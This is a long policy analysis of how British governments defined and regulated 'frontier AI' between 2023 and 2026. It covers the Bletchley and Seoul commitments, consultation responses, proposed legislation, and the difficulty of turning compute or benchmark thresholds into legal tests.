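Critics objected to the category before the government adopted it. In July 2023, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of governance, regulation and attention. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes the remark and reports that several critics suspected AI companies of using the concept to delay rules for products they were already selling.

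The British definition later addressed half of the complaint by including GPT-4 and its closest rivals, but the other half still applied. The Institute had explained in July that the term had no consistent definition and that there was no agreed way to measure whether a model was at the frontier. It also predicted that people would stop calling the leading models of the day "frontier" as technology advanced. Businesses, however, might keep using those models for years.

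The Institute also objected to the summit's scope, saying that a narrow focus on frontier AI "risks overlooking many other important AI harms, challenges and solutions". Allan Nixon, who worked at the think tank Onward and had advised a previous Prime Minister, agreed that the scope was too narrow. Jack Stilgoe suggested other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, workers' rights, privacy and the rights of artists and writers whose work AI companies use.

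Officials said in the introduction that these subjects were important and that other processes were dealing with them. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper they referred to "makes no regulatory changes". That was correct, but a regulator may already have the powers it needs. Equality law, for example, did not have to change to cover a biased hiring tool. Edwards's point is much stronger for sub-frontier foundation models, because the white paper had considered new rules for LLMs and postponed them.

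Other critics objected to the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology*, published in the journal AI and Ethics in 2024, argues that "we should reject" the term. PoliticsHome's *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, an opinion article published before the summit, argues that "frontier" recalls colonial expansion and suggests an empty future to be discovered, although every real frontier had inhabitants who suffered as it advanced. In the article's view, the word directs attention to a fantastic future while people are already dealing with biased data, fabricated images, surveillance and the environmental cost of computing.

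Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) warns that talk of an AI frontier could give technology companies a "permission structure" for exploitation, as land grabs and gold rushes did in American history. The title's phrase "uncontrolled AI" fits the British case poorly. Ministers adopted the term "frontier AI" to explain why such models needed more scrutiny, and used it in the name of a body that tested them. There is little sign that the metaphor of open land persuaded British officials to leave the leading companies alone, though it may well appeal to investors.

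The claim about attention is harder to dismiss. Officials had a limited number of researchers and two days at Bletchley, and they used both mostly for misuse and loss of control. But they were choosing which risks to focus on, and could have made the same choice without the word "frontier". The word had also appeared in work on more ordinary problems. For example, the 2019 Chinese article on medicine that Making Science Public found called for a global framework to make medical AI ethical and trustworthy.

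Academics have continued to use the term despite these objections. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* acknowledges Helfrich's criticism but adopts the British definition. Its stated reason is to follow the usage of governments and leading companies, which is a matter of convenience and does not answer the criticism.

Supporters of special rules for frontier AI can answer the charge that they neglect present harms, because a person can consistently want both those rules and stronger action on hiring tools and deepfakes. Anderljung's group wrote in 2023 that existing harms also needed urgent attention, and proposed its rules as an addition to others. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers of frontier models should need official approval, argues that AI already causes significant harm and that this will grow as models improve. Its examples include prejudice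 against speakers of certain dialects in AI judgements about employability, and fake nude images of women in Serbia. Both are close to the test cases that the British scope left out. The harder problem is that ministers and regulators have limited time, and a term prominent in speeches and budgets can determine what they do first.

In September 2023, Hogarth told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that putting national security first was a matter of sequence. The committee was not convinced, and its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), supports the government's general approach but concludes that it had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety".

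It called for more effort to help British companies and universities benefit from the technology, because a country that only studied risk would depend on foreign suppliers and have little influence over international standards. It also called for more attention to near-term risks. It judged that the most immediate security threats came from AI making existing crimes easier and cheaper, in cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation. Criminals don't always need the best model for these purposes, so a policy focused on the frontier could miss much of the danger.

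The committee disagreed with the government mostly about how much weight to give extreme risks. It defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain and tens of billions in financial damage, and thought one was possible but unlikely within three years. It was concerned that nobody had agreed on warning signs, but considered fears of a threat to all human life exaggerated.

The committee included the government's definition of frontier AI in a list of key terms, but it studied large language models, a category that does not depend on how a model ranks against others. It recommended compulsory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models". Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, again called for proportionate tests of such models in the Lords in November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). The phrase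 "high-risk high-impact" could cover a widely used model even after a rival had overtaken it. But somebody would have to decide what counts as high risk, which the relative definition had allowed officials to avoid.

Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues later argued in *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* that governments described generative AI as a historic turning point but responded with voluntary commitments, non-binding codes and light-touch safety institutes. They considered these measures far too small for the problem governments said they faced. Earlier critics had asked the government to look at more kinds of harm, and Leslie and colleagues add that it did too little even about the harms it had chosen to address.

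### Whether models behind the frontier are dangerous

Excluding foundation models below the frontier would matter little if those models were safe. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* had warned that they might not be, but in 2023 there was little evidence to test that warning.

Some of DSIT's evidence about the risks of frontier AI nevertheless came from older models. To illustrate how AI might manipulate people, DSIT described a companion chatbot that ran on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. The chatbot quickly won its users' trust, and one user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". To show how hard it was to recognise machine-written text, DSIT cited an experiment in which people identified the largest GPT-3 model's work only about 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing. By October 2023, GPT-4 was far ahead of GPT-3, so the diagram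 would have placed GPT-3 out of scope, even though it could still win trust or write a plausible news story.

The AI Security Institute's comparisons from 2025 and 2026 provided better evidence, putting open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. If a closed model had a worrying ability when it was released, anyone could therefore be able to download an open model with the same ability roughly half a year later and use it without a company monitoring them.

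For example, if open models kept to GLM-5.2's lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, they would have matched the leading models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, between August and November. This projection rests on one comparison, and the lag could change. Even so, anyone who thought Mythos Preview dangerous in April had little reason to ignore an equally capable open model in the autumn just because Anthropic and OpenAI had more capable models by then.

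A lag of several months does, however, give companies and governments time to fix weaknesses that the leading models have revealed, which is an argument for testing frontier models first, as the summit encouraged. The institute's comparison also measured performance on hacking tasks, not damage to real victims, and success at hacking does not prove that the same model could help make a biological weapon. Not every model behind the frontier is a serious threat, since many are small and the best of them are much more capable than the rest.

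The evidence does undermine using a model's rank as a substitute for its danger. In the 2023 introduction, officials based their call for urgent action on models "many times more powerful" than those then available, which might reach people who wished Britain harm. By 2026, some models that fit this description were behind the frontier, and anyone could download them. Read literally, the diagram would put these models out of scope, because the frontier moves forward each year.

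## What the framing meant for regulation

Focusing on the leading models singled out very few companies, although a model's rank is a poor guide to its danger. Few firms could afford to train such a model in 2023, so officials could name nearly all of them. If the gravest risks came from those firms' models, the government could place duties on them and leave other companies to their existing regulators.

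### Separating development from use

This reasoning let ministers keep the approach of the March 2023 white paper, under which regulators deal with AI according to its use. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, the government wrote that this approach was still more effective "for the large majority of AI systems", but it treated the development of the most capable models as a separate problem. A bank that put a chatbot on its website would still answer to the Financial Conduct Authority, but the company that trained the underlying model might have duties of its own.

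The government illustrated the need for this with an invented case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's foundation model. The tool rejects a well-suited candidate, and her discrimination claim reveals that the developer trained the model on biased employment records. The law commonly places liability on the last firm in the chain, here the accountants, and only sometimes on the firm just above it. The developer could best have prevented the fault but has little legal reason to do so. Other small firms may avoid AI for fear of a similar claim.

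The case supports placing duties on developers but gives little reason to limit those duties to frontier models. The harm is discrimination, which the summit's organisers had left to other bodies, and an older or cheaper model could cause it just as easily. How far a flaw spreads depends on how many people build on the model. To justify limiting the duties to frontier models, the government had to add that existing regulation covered highly capable general-purpose systems the least, and that these systems presented "some of the greatest potential risk".

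Officials had also changed their account of where risk comes from. The white paper said that risk depended on how people use a system, but *Emerging processes*, the government's October 2023 list of safety practices, called capabilities "the key driver of risk". Each view suits some harms. A regulator can deal with a faulty CV filter by supervising the employer who uses it, but for a model that could help design a pathogen, it makes more sense to start with the developer.

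### What officials asked for before Bletchley

Michelle Donelan wrote to seven "frontier AI companies" before the summit and asked them to publish their safety policies. On 27 October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology named six that were doing so: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. By February, the government counted all seven as doing so. Meta was included although its best model, Llama 2, was probably behind the frontier. Officials seem to have picked prominent developers without checking each one's models against the definition.

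The request covered nine areas of safety, and *Emerging processes* described what good practice in each might look like. Many leading companies had already voluntarily committed to six of the nine in July 2023.

| Process | Examples of what a company could do |
|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Set limits on risk in advance, choose safeguards for each level, and prepare to pause if they are not in place |
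| Model evaluations and red teaming (testing a system as an attacker would) | Look for dangerous capabilities, poor controllability, societal harms and weak security |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments about planned training runs, incidents and near misses |
| Security controls | Protect the trained model from theft |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a way to report flaws |
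| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Explore watermarks and databases of AI outputs |
| Research on risks | Study the dangers of frontier AI and share the findings |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Watch for harmful use and prepare for the worst cases |
| Data input controls and audits | Remove training data likely to give a model dangerous abilities |

Some of these practices would have been demanding. Before training a model, a developer would tell the authorities how much compute it planned to use, where the computers were, and why the risk was acceptable. It would give outside evaluators enough time, permission to fine-tune the model, and a version without its safety features, since a thief or a determined user might remove those anyway. A developer that crossed one of its own risk thresholds without the agreed safeguards would be ready to halt training or restrict customers'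 access. Developers might warn customers beforehand that this could happen.

However, all of this was optional, and a company that ignored the whole list broke no law. The government called the document a "potential menu", said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination" of policies, and left companies to judge which ones applied to them. Publication did put some pressure on companies, because researchers and journalists could compare their policies. But a firm could satisfy Donelan's request by accurately describing modest precautions.

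### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea co-hosted a second summit, where companies made promises about their future conduct. The UK government published these as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The document's definition of frontier AI closely follows the Bletchley wording. However, it covers "models or systems", so it can include a model together with its tools and filters, which the 2023 definition did not mention. It also drops the word "today's" from the comparison with "the most advanced models", but still does not give a date for that comparison.

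Sixteen companies signed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among them. The other three were Meta, Inflection AI and xAI. The government had added more names by February 2025.

The signatories were a much larger group than the two to four frontier developers that Ben Brooks of Stability AI had counted eight months earlier. They included the Abu Dhabi laboratory whose open model Brooks had compared with GPT-3.5. The commitments apply only to frontier models and systems, so on a strict reading, a signatory that had none was promising nothing about its current products, and the commitments would apply to it only if it later developed one.

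The companies promised to:

- assess the risks of their frontier models, including before release
- publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- assign responsibility for this work inside the company and give it enough resources
- tell the public how they were keeping the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

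The companies' strongest promise was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if these precautions could not keep its risks below the thresholds. This wording comes from *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that reproduces part of the text. But The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that the thresholds had yet to be set and were due before the next summit, in France in 2025. Each company would set its own, so it could make the promise easy to keep by setting them high.

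The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty, and there was already reason to doubt that they would be enough. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had yet to give AISI this access. When Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

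In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without publishing details of its safety tests at the same time. Google said that it was keeping its commitments, and no official body had the job of deciding who was right.

### The government's conditions for binding duties

In its February 2024 consultation response, three months before the Seoul summit, the government explained when it might go beyond voluntary measures. The response described "frontier AI" as the term the government had used for the 2023 Bletchley summit and said that the new proposals would focus on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI". The definition barely changed. It was still based on how a model compared with other models, although the new name suggested a fixed level of ability.

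The government didn't explain why it preferred the new name. One advantage was that it allowed a matching name for specialised systems. The response distinguished three categories:

- **Highly capable general-purpose AI:** foundation models that perform a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the leading models.
- **Highly capable narrow AI:** foundation models that perform a narrow set of tasks, normally in one field such as biology, with capabilities that match or exceed the leading models.
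- **Agentic AI:** systems that can complete long tasks in many steps, using tools such as the internet or narrow AI models.

These categories overlap. An agent that runs on GPT-4 belongs to the third and contains a model from the first. Defining narrow AI as a kind of foundation model is also odd, because the response's glossary says a foundation model can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The summit's diagram had included narrow systems if they were dangerous, but the new category included them if they were among the most capable. A biological design tool could therefore drop out of the category when a better one appeared, although the response said dangerous narrow systems might need measures of their own.

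At first, only developers of general-purpose systems were to face new duties. The government thought that narrow systems were more likely to fall within an existing regulator's remit. This is true of a program that reads medical scans, but much less so of biological design tools, which no British regulator required developers to test. The response raised questions about how people could trace agents' actions, approve them in advance and interrupt them, but proposed no separate duties for agents.

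The duties it had in mind for general-purpose developers included openness about training data, risk management, rules on corporate governance, and action against misuse or unfair bias. Officials would identify the developers with thresholds based on compute and capability tests. But before legislating, the government wanted to be satisfied that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- it had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way
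- it could not rely on all the relevant companies to carry out voluntary measures effectively
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- compulsory measures would reduce risk significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

The five conditions set a high bar for legislation. Within three months, Politico's report on access to models suggested that the government could not rely on every company, but that concerned only one of the conditions. The last required officials to judge a rule's effects before trying it. The government expected every country to need legislation eventually, "once understanding of risk has matured", but it did not explain how to tell when that had happened. No particular event would therefore have committed ministers to introducing a bill.

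Donelan defended the caution on the day of publication. She told the Lords Communications and Digital Committee that "lurching towards legislation" could "bind our hands", according to Computer Weekly. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the case for new laws but thought the government risked needless delay. The response itself contained an argument for moving sooner, because it warned that competition might cause companies' interests to diverge from the public good, and that voluntary measures would become much harder to govern as more firms built highly capable systems. The government promised an update on the proposed duties by the end of 2024, but the Conservatives lost the July election before publishing one.

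### Labour's "most powerful AI models"

Labour's June 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party had changed the name again but still defined the models by comparison with others. "Most powerful" is vaguer than "match or exceed" because it leaves open how close to the top a model must be. The phrase "handful of companies" gave voters a clearer idea of the intended scope, because it implied that most businesses would face no new rules.

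The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's legislative plans, was more tentative that July. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models, but listed no AI bill. In 2025, a minister told the Lords that the planned law would not cover what existing regulators could do, but would look at artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2025). Labour thus kept the Conservatives' separation of development from use. But the reference to artificial general intelligence made the target less clear, because it added an absolute level of ability to a category defined by comparison with other systems.

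In June 2025, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the law by at least a year. They had planned a short bill, mainly about large language models, that would have required companies to submit their models to AISI for testing. Now they wanted a comprehensive bill that also covered copyright. This gave up much of the practical advantage of the frontier category, which was that a bill on safety testing could apply to only a few developers. Copyright rules would affect many more AI companies, as well as publishers, musicians and artists.

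The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill either. In a Lords debate on his own proposal the next month, recorded in Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, Lord Holmes of Richmond called for "cross-sector, principles-based, outcomes-focused" legislation to protect citizens, consumers and creative workers. Such a law would not need a frontier category. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill" and to AISI's work, according to Westminster Brief.

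### New powers through a cyber security bill

By September 2026, the government's position had begun to shift. A spokesperson said that ministers "should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient", according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Such powers would apply to a system because of the risk it posed, whether or not it was among the most advanced.

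The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave Parliament more detail on 12 October in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The statement refers to "frontier AI agents", "advanced AI" and "the most advanced AI systems" without defining any of them. It also uses "frontier AI" for technology the government was using itself. Two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government code, and Narayan announced an urgent extension of this "frontier AI hardening". The new term could now describe technology ministers wanted to adopt, much as "foundation models" had in April 2023.

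The government still had to persuade companies to give it access to new models. Narayan told MPs that ministers had worked with the companies and the American government so that AISI would "retain access" to models before their release. The talks had taken place at Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had brought developers together, and at the United Nations in New York. AISI was now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

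Ministers turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for legal powers. The bill, already before the Lords, protects essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. Narayan said ministers were considering how it could cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control, including by having organisations report near misses. *Emerging processes* had suggested such reports to developers three years earlier. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

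The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. The amendment left much of the detail to secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Smith (2026) gave a more alarming account in an opinion article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests of their own, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

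Smith also said that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the bill could treat the model and its developer as a critical supplier, even if the model was open-weight. On this reading, the government could regulate developers through their customers, whether or not their models matched the best in the world. The bill could cover the open-weight GLM-5.2 if a power company relied on it, but might not cover a more capable model that no essential service used. The clause would therefore bring in some models that the summit's scope had left out, without having to define frontier AI.

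Some parliamentarians wanted to go further. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a "kill switch" that would let the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk, Computer Weekly reported. In a parliamentary amendment paper, Lord Clement-Jones referred to a new clause that would give AISI powers of inspection and enforcement. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks to address.

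In November, a Commons select committee concluded that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British arrangements. At least five concern things that companies had already promised, or officials had already requested, in 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | Voluntary arrangement, 2023–24 | Gap identified in November 2026 |
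|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Leading companies agreed at Bletchley to testing before release | No statutory power to obtain access |
| Unacceptable risk | Seoul signatories agreed to set their own thresholds | No official definition of acceptable harms and thresholds |
| Outside checks | *Emerging processes* suggested independent evaluators | No independent verification of safety claims |
| Incidents | *Emerging processes* suggested reporting incidents and near misses | No mandatory reporting |
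| Stopping a model | Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not control | No power to restrict or halt deployment |

The Committee thought that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. It recommended a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside more targeted laws. It also pointed out that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond British jurisdiction. The government would therefore find it hard to compel these companies to comply, even though the framing had made them easy to identify.

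### Whether such rules concentrate power

Rules for a few leading developers might also help those developers stay in front. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning free online, argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published within days of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Howard compared foundation models to general-purpose tools such as computers. A developer cannot guarantee that a model will never help a criminal, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer. A licensing system that demanded such a guarantee would in effect prohibit developers from releasing powerful models openly.

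Howard thought this would be dangerous precisely if the models were as powerful as supporters of licensing feared, because a few companies would have full use of them while everybody else had only the limited products those companies chose to sell. Anyone who stole the models or took control of the companies would gain the same advantage. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses and keep access broad so that many people could study the models and build defences.

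Anderljung's group had conceded much of this in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which warned that licensing could concentrate power and let companies influence their regulators. But Howard's argument is strongest against licences, which the British government never proposed. It is weaker against a duty to test a model and report the results, because that does not prohibit a newcomer from building one.

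Complying with regulatory duties costs money, which a large company can absorb more easily than a start-up. In February 2024, the government asked how it could avoid "barriers to market entry and scale-up". Limiting the duties to the leading models is part of the answer. A small firm would have no duties until its models caught up, but it would then face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

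The Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that the lack of such rules could hurt small companies too. If existing regulators cannot reach the developers of large models, they may place too much of the burden on smaller firms. The government's story about Count Your Pennies illustrates the same problem. This argument is convincing on liability, but it does not address Howard's worry about open models. The government recognised the conflict, writing that open release had been beneficial overall but asking whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on it. Such controls would prevent others from studying and improving a developer's model, so any gain in safety would come with some of the concentration that Howard feared.

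The voluntary system also gives companies room to influence officials. AISI cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer agrees, so the government has a reason to stay on good terms with the firms it is meant to scrutinise. A legal right of access would reduce this influence but not remove it, because the government would still need experts, and many of those who understand these models best have worked for the firms that build them.

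Smith was more worried that Britain would lose access to foreign models because of regulation, since the country has no general-purpose developer of its own. The article cites GovAI research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU, and attributes this to "regulatory friction". Other British rules may have contributed, but duties on frontier developers cannot have caused the delays, because the UK had not imposed any. The figures show that companies are willing to release models later in some countries than in others, and a government that depends on those models has to take that into account when deciding how much to demand.

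## Turning a capability definition into a legal test

If Parliament passes a law for the developers of the most powerful models, each company will need to know whether the law covers it. The 2023 definition did not need to be that precise, because officials chose whom to invite to the Bletchley summit and no court could fine a company for misreading the word "match" in the definition. A legal duty needs a clearer boundary, especially if it starts before a model exists.

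### What a law needs from its definition

Suppose a law required developers to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it. A company planning to start training in January would need to know by then whether the duty applied. But the British definition depends on how a model's capabilities compare with those of its rivals, which the company could test only after training the model.

*Frontier AI Regulation* discusses in an appendix how to turn its definition into a legal test. Because regulation could cover development as well as release, the paper says developers should be able to tell in advance whether the rules would apply to a planned model. It suggests defining frontier AI by how a company makes a model (the data, algorithms and compute it uses) instead of by how the finished model performs. Drawing on legal scholarship, it also says a definition should be precise enough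 to settle each case, clear to people without expert knowledge, easy to apply, and able to accommodate technical progress. The definition should cover all the cases that need regulating and no others.

The British wording is clear to a lay reader and doesn't depend on any particular technology. But it is imprecise, and applying it would require a programme of tests whose results a company could dispute.

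Vague wording in a statute can lead to lawsuits. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a dispute over an American law on the efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010, the Department of Energy decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the law ambiguous and accepted the department's reading as reasonable, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abolished. A motor's power can at least be measured in horsepower, but a developer and a regulator who disagreed about whether one model's capabilities "match" another's would first have to agree on what to measure.

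Lawmakers can reduce the problem by putting a broad definition in the statute and letting a regulator write a more exact one. A statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge, while a regulator can usually revise its rules faster. In Britain, an Act would state the principle and secondary legislation would set the figures.

### Possible tests

A list of dangerous capabilities would follow the purpose of the law most closely. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes one scheme in which an expert regulator would keep the list and revise it with experience. Lawmakers could limit the regulator's power to extend the list by naming the factors it must weigh, such as the scale and probability of the harm a model would add. The appendix suggests a scale like that of the UK National Risk Register, the government's assessment of possible emergencies, but says such estimates would probably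 be very difficult and contentious. Because a list identifies dangerous models only after developers have trained them, it would work better for a rule about releasing models than for one about training them.

A compute threshold is much easier to apply in advance. Training runs are so expensive that developers plan their size carefully, and a regulator can check the figure. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms without anyone having to assess their models. The appendix gives 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as an example, with an estimated cost of about $100 million or more in 2023.

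Compute is an imperfect test because it is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A compute threshold also gives developers a reason to make their models appear to fall below it. Toner and Fist, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and at CNAS, ran workshops on defining frontier AI in the summer of 2023. They compared a compute threshold with the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which leads some customers to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer might similarly find creative ways to count the compute used for a model.

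Two organisations could also exceed the threshold together without either doing so alone. If one openly released a model trained with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and another trained it further with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Anderljung's group suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold, which here means from 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

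A regulator could instead compare each planned model with the most capable model shown to be safe. If a tested model lacked dangerous capabilities, developers could assume that weaker models lacked them too, and the rules would cover only models likely to surpass it. The rules would cover fewer models as regulators learned more. Similarly, under American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known substances, and manufacturers need a licence to make anything new.

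This test resembles the British definition, but it never uses a dangerous model as the standard of comparison, and a dangerous model stays in the class no matter how many other models surpass it.

It is hard to predict which models will be weaker. A planned model might use less compute than a model already judged safe but have a better algorithm or dataset, and the regulator would need commercially sensitive details to judge whether the difference mattered. Somebody would also have to declare a model safe. The UK government said in its February 2024 consultation response that AISI would not designate any system as "safe", because it was unclear whether the available techniques could justify that judgement.

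Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, measure capability more directly than compute does. But a law that named particular benchmarks would soon be out of date, because the best models reach the top scores on most of them within months or years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to solve this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

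score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When C equals D, the model scores 50 percent. Because capability and difficulty are on the same scale, researchers can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

A regulator could use such a scale to define "match". Ho and colleagues gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a capability score of 1.60 and Claude 2 a score of 1.40. Claude 2 would therefore have matched GPT-4 if a match meant scoring within 0.25, but not if it meant scoring within 0.1. The looser threshold is consistent with the government's decision to name the models behind both ChatGPT and Claude as frontier AI.

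The scale cannot settle every dispute. Its creators acknowledge that no single number fully describes a model. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. Scores also depend on the prompt, tools and computing time that testers allow, and a developer can only forecast a score before training.

The remaining option is to base the test on the developer's annual revenue or number of users. Revenue is easy to check, companies know it in advance, and a high threshold puts the costs on firms that can afford them. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very dangerous one. The number of users is a better guide to how far a fault could spread. A user threshold would suit harms such as the biased recruitment tool in the government's story about Count Your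 Pennies, but the number of users is only known after release.

Toner and Fist concluded that compute could be useful but was unlikely to be a complete solution, and considered combining it with other criteria. Lawmakers could start with a very high compute threshold and use other tests to bring in more models, or they could start with a broad definition and let companies show that they should be exempt. Toner and Fist thought the most feasible definition was a relative one, covering models at or beyond the current cutting edge, but acknowledged that governments would probably also have to manage dangerous models that were less advanced.

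The article's definition suited the duty it was meant for, which was to give the government information about new models, for instance through a register. A company that registered a harmless model by mistake would lose little, but the same mistake would do it far more harm if the law required a licence. Staff from OpenAI and Microsoft contributed to the workshops, and Toner was on the board of OpenAI's non-profit. But the article's doubts about compulsory safety measures rest mainly on the lack of mature tests and of expertise in government, which are problems regardless of who raises them.

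### The government's two proxies

British ministers came closest to choosing a test in the February 2024 response, which proposed "dynamic thresholds" that could change quickly as AI developed. The government would initially forecast a model's capabilities using two proxies, the compute used to train it and capability benchmarks in areas where high ability might bring high risk. It thought this combination predicted capabilities "reasonably well", at least for now, but that it might need a range of thresholds.

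Half of those who answered the consultation's questions on foundation models considered compute an inadequate proxy. Some recommended judging models by their capabilities and applications. The government agreed that compute was imperfect and said it would base requirements on capabilities and their risks wherever possible. It kept compute because some controls might have to be in place before anyone knew what a model could do.

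That reasoning is sound, but it leaves open how the two proxies, compute and benchmark results, would work together. If a model had to meet both thresholds, an efficient model with worrying abilities could avoid regulation because its developer had used little compute. If meeting either were enough, a huge but harmless model would face the same duties as a dangerous one. The government asked what a "compound threshold" might look like but gave no figure for compute and named no benchmarks. If it wanted to forecast a model's abilities before training, it would also have to use benchmark results from earlier or smaller models.

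### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. DSIT's discussion paper reported research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halved compute requirements each year for vision and language models.

The effect is easy to illustrate. Suppose that a law covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and that a model just above the line has a capability that worries the government. If the compute needed for that capability halves every year, then after three years a developer needs:

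10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 2<sup>3</sup> = 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

In this hypothetical example, the new model is as capable as the old one but uses an eighth of the compute, and the law doesn't apply to it. Newer estimates of how fast efficiency improves are mostly higher than the rate used here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found efficiency improved by a factor of about 2 to 6 a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.83 a year.

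Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that algorithms improved 6-fold a year. They first measured how much capability rose with compute within families of Llama models, whose members shared the same training recipe. They then subtracted the part of leading models' yearly progress that growth in compute explained, and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The three Llama families gave very different results, so the plausible range ran from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

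| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years for the capability that first took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2 times (DSIT's discussion paper) | 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 2.83 times (earlier estimate) | 4.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |

Anderljung's group suggested a threshold that falls automatically, much as some sums of money in American law rise with inflation. A formula would adjust it based on how new models perform on standard benchmarks. Estimates of how fast it should fall vary widely, so the formula should not assume a fixed rate. If Parliament wrote an annual halving into law but the threshold needed to fall sixfold each year, it would be 27 times too high after three years.

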